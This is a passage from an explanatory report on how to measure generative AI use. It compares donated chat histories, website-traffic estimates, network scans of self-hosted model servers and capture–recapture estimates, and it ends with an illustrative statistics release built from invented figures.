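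A few active people also account for much of the data. Participants had 162 conversations on average, but the median was 60. Someone at the 75th percentile had 193, about 13 times as many as someone at the 25th. Percentages of conversations therefore mostly describe heavy users, unless researchers calculate each person's shares and then average them.

Complete histories let researchers follow the same people over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 users' first three active months with their last three, which were typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points overall, and rose for 81% of users. A change in the mix of customers cannot explain this rise, as it could for a similar trend in a provider's totals.

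This category's share of conversations is less certain than its growth. By the end of the period, the classifier put about a fifth of conversations in it. One of the researchers checked a sample of 194 conversations by hand. Only 35% of those labeled with this category belonged in it, and the classifier had found 78% of those that did belong. Applying both rates gives a corrected share of 0.20 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78, or about 9%, but this is rough because the sample was small.

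Independent researchers can also study uses that don't fit a provider's categories. OpenAI's standard list of subjects has no category for translation between Urdu and English, which was the largest single topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations.

All three donation studies cover only ChatGPT. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that their study misses people who reach AI through WhatsApp, search engines or Google's Gemini. They found that the share of conversations delegating a task to ChatGPT had not grown. Participants may have delegated no more than before, or they may have moved that work to other AI tools. Someone who moved all their programming to Claude or to a local model would leave the same ChatGPT history as someone who had stopped programming with AI.

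A browser extension can track people's activity across several websites. The National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* describes a panel that uses one. About 10,000 people have participated since November 2022, and 2,000 to 3,000 are active now. The Observatory plans to release data on generative AI use. An extension would not record activity in phone apps or in programming tools outside the browser. It would record use of a local model only if the person opened the model in a browser window and the extension recorded pages served from the same computer.

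Consent is also complicated because people write about relatives, colleagues and employers who haven't agreed to share anything. In the four-country study, software on the participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload, and participants could withdraw. The histories could still identify someone, so the researchers decided not to publish them. They released labels for each conversation, such as its subject and month, and will let academics apply for access to part of the text.

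### Counting visitors and servers

*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, a June 2026 analysis hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), estimates use from website traffic, so it doesn't need volunteers to share their conversations. It takes estimates of unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites from the data company Similarweb and divides them by each country's population. Average use across the countries it covers rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. In Singapore, it rose from 36% to 63%.

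This measure counts each visitor once, even if they use all three sites. It applies the same method to every country each month, which is rare in surveys. The denominator includes children, so the figures are not comparable with Pew's. If children made up a fifth of a population and none of them used chatbots, users who made up 28% of the population would make up 35% of adults.

The paper leaves out other chatbot sites because nearly everyone who visits them also visits one of the main three. Pew's results support this for the United States, where 49% of adults use some chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT. At most 5% therefore use only chatbots other than ChatGPT, and some of them use Gemini or Claude. The more serious gap, which the paper acknowledges, is use through APIs and inside other software. If a company replaced 1,000 employees' visits to ChatGPT with an internal assistant, measured use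 would fall. Similarweb also relies on its own panel and estimates, so any bias in them carries over to the paper's results.

Network scans can find some of the self-hosted models that web traffic data misses. A scanner sends a short request to a very large number of public internet addresses and records which ones reply as model-running software would. Some servers also list the models installed on them. Security researchers run these scans mainly to find unprotected servers.

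Programs for running models at home usually accept requests only from the same computer unless the owner changes a setting, so scans miss most laptops and well-protected company servers. The count is only a rough minimum for self-hosting, because it can be inflated by servers that appear under several addresses over time and by decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. If a scan found 10,000 servers in January and 6,000 in June, the owners might have secured the missing servers rather than stopped using them.

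### Estimating what the lists miss

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much both miss. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in a second catch are marked.

In a hypothetical country, one list contains 400 firms that host their own models, and a second list contains 300. Sixty firms are on both. If the lists are independent, the first list should contain the same share of the second list's firms as of all self-hosting firms. That share is 60 out of 300, or 20%. The 400 firms on the first list are therefore about a fifth of the total:

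estimated total = 400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000

The two lists together contain 640 different firms (400 + 300 − 60), so about 1,360 of the estimated 2,000 are on neither. Because only 60 firms are on both lists, the total has a 95% range of roughly 1,600 to 2,400 from chance alone.

A link between the two lists can cause more error than chance. Suppose one list comes from job advertisements for engineers who can run open-weight models, and the other from sellers of specialised servers. Large technology firms are likely to be on both, which makes the overlap bigger and the estimate too low. If the true total were 3,000, independent lists would share about 40 firms. The link could raise this to 60, and the formula would still give 2,000.

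The estimate can also be too high. If firms that buy servers tend to hire outside consultants instead of advertising for engineers, the lists will share too few names. With a true total of 1,200, independent lists would have 100 firms in common, but an overlap of 60 would again produce an estimate of 2,000. A third list can help researchers detect such links by comparing the overlaps among all three, but it cannot rule out a common cause that affects every list.

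Poor matching creates a similar bias. If a firm appears under its brand name on one list and its legal name on the other, a computer may treat it as two firms. Missing 15 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate to about 2,667.

The method also misses firms that had no chance of being on one of the lists. A network scan is therefore a poor choice of list, because it cannot detect firms whose servers never answer outside requests. A random survey of firms is much better, because selection does not depend on who advertises jobs or buys servers. Refusals can still make the lists dependent, for example if secretive firms decline the survey and also avoid advertising jobs publicly.

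Even a perfect estimate would count firms rather than measure how much AI they use, so a telephone company that processes billions of tokens a day and a shop with one laptop would each add one to the total.

### What a combined statistic could publish

A statistics office could combine these sources, using a random survey to estimate the overall level of use, provider and host records to track changes between surveys, and overlapping lists to indicate how much local use the survey missed. The table below uses invented numbers to show what a release might contain for an imaginary country with 100,000 firms of at least ten employees.

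| Where the model runs | Firms using it in the past two weeks | Range allowing for missing use | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | 30,000 | 29,000 to 36,000 | Employees' private accounts |
| A hosting company's servers | 6,000 | 5,000 to 8,000 | Firms unsure who runs the model |
| The firm's own computers | 2,000 | 1,600 to 4,000 | Few cases and dependence between lists |
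| Any of these, each firm counted once | 33,000 | 32,000 to 40,000 | All of the above |

The population and period must stay fixed so that readers can tell growth from a change in who is included. Separate rows show when use has moved from one place to another rather than fallen. If 1,000 firms replaced a provider's API with their own installations, the first row would fall and the third would rise, while the total stayed the same. The upper limit for local use is set high to allow for the possibility that dependence between the two lists doubled the number of matches from 30 to 60.

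When new technology requires new questions, as it sometimes will, the office could give the old wording to a random half of its sample and the new wording to the other half. Small samples are of little use for this. Imagining the Digital Future asked some of its questions of half-samples of 261 and 239 people, with margins of error of 7 and 7.5 percentage points. The difference between the two halves has a margin of about 10 points, too wide to detect the seven-point wording effect in the earlier illustration. With 5,000 firms in each half, the margin would be about 1.3 points.

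The office should also say how it found its respondents. *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a standard from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, requires survey organisations to state whether a sample was random, volunteer, AI-generated or a combination. A release that combined a random survey with donated conversations would need to identify the source of each figure.

Privacy is a good reason to leave conversations out of the main statistic. Survey respondents can report where a model runs and what kind of work it does without sharing their conversations. Donated conversations would be more useful in a smaller, separate study to check what people mean when they report using AI for "research" or "advice". Matching lists of firms is less intrusive than matching individuals, but it would still reveal which companies host their own models, so the office would have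 to keep the names confidential.

The survey is expensive when the behaviour is rare, because it needs a large sample. If 2% of firms ran models locally, a random sample of 5,000 would find about 100 and put the national total between about 1,600 and 2,400. Halving that range would take a sample of 20,000. At the rates Karnam and colleagues paid for a survey and a conversation history, paying 5,000 volunteers would cost $35,000, much less than staff, recruitment and secure storage.

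Publication delays are harder to avoid. Pew published its February survey in June, and the OECD analysis appeared three months after its data ended. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway more than tripled between April and July 2026, so a survey could be out of date before it is published.

The office could use provider records to estimate the number of users between surveys, with a stated allowance for changes in the share of users the records cover. Suppose a January survey finds 10 million weekly users, and the providers' combined records, with duplicates removed, contain 6 million of them. In April the records show 6.6 million. If they still cover 60% of users, the total is now 11 million, but if coverage has fallen to 50%, the total is 13.2 million. The office could publish that range in April and narrow it when the next survey results arrive.
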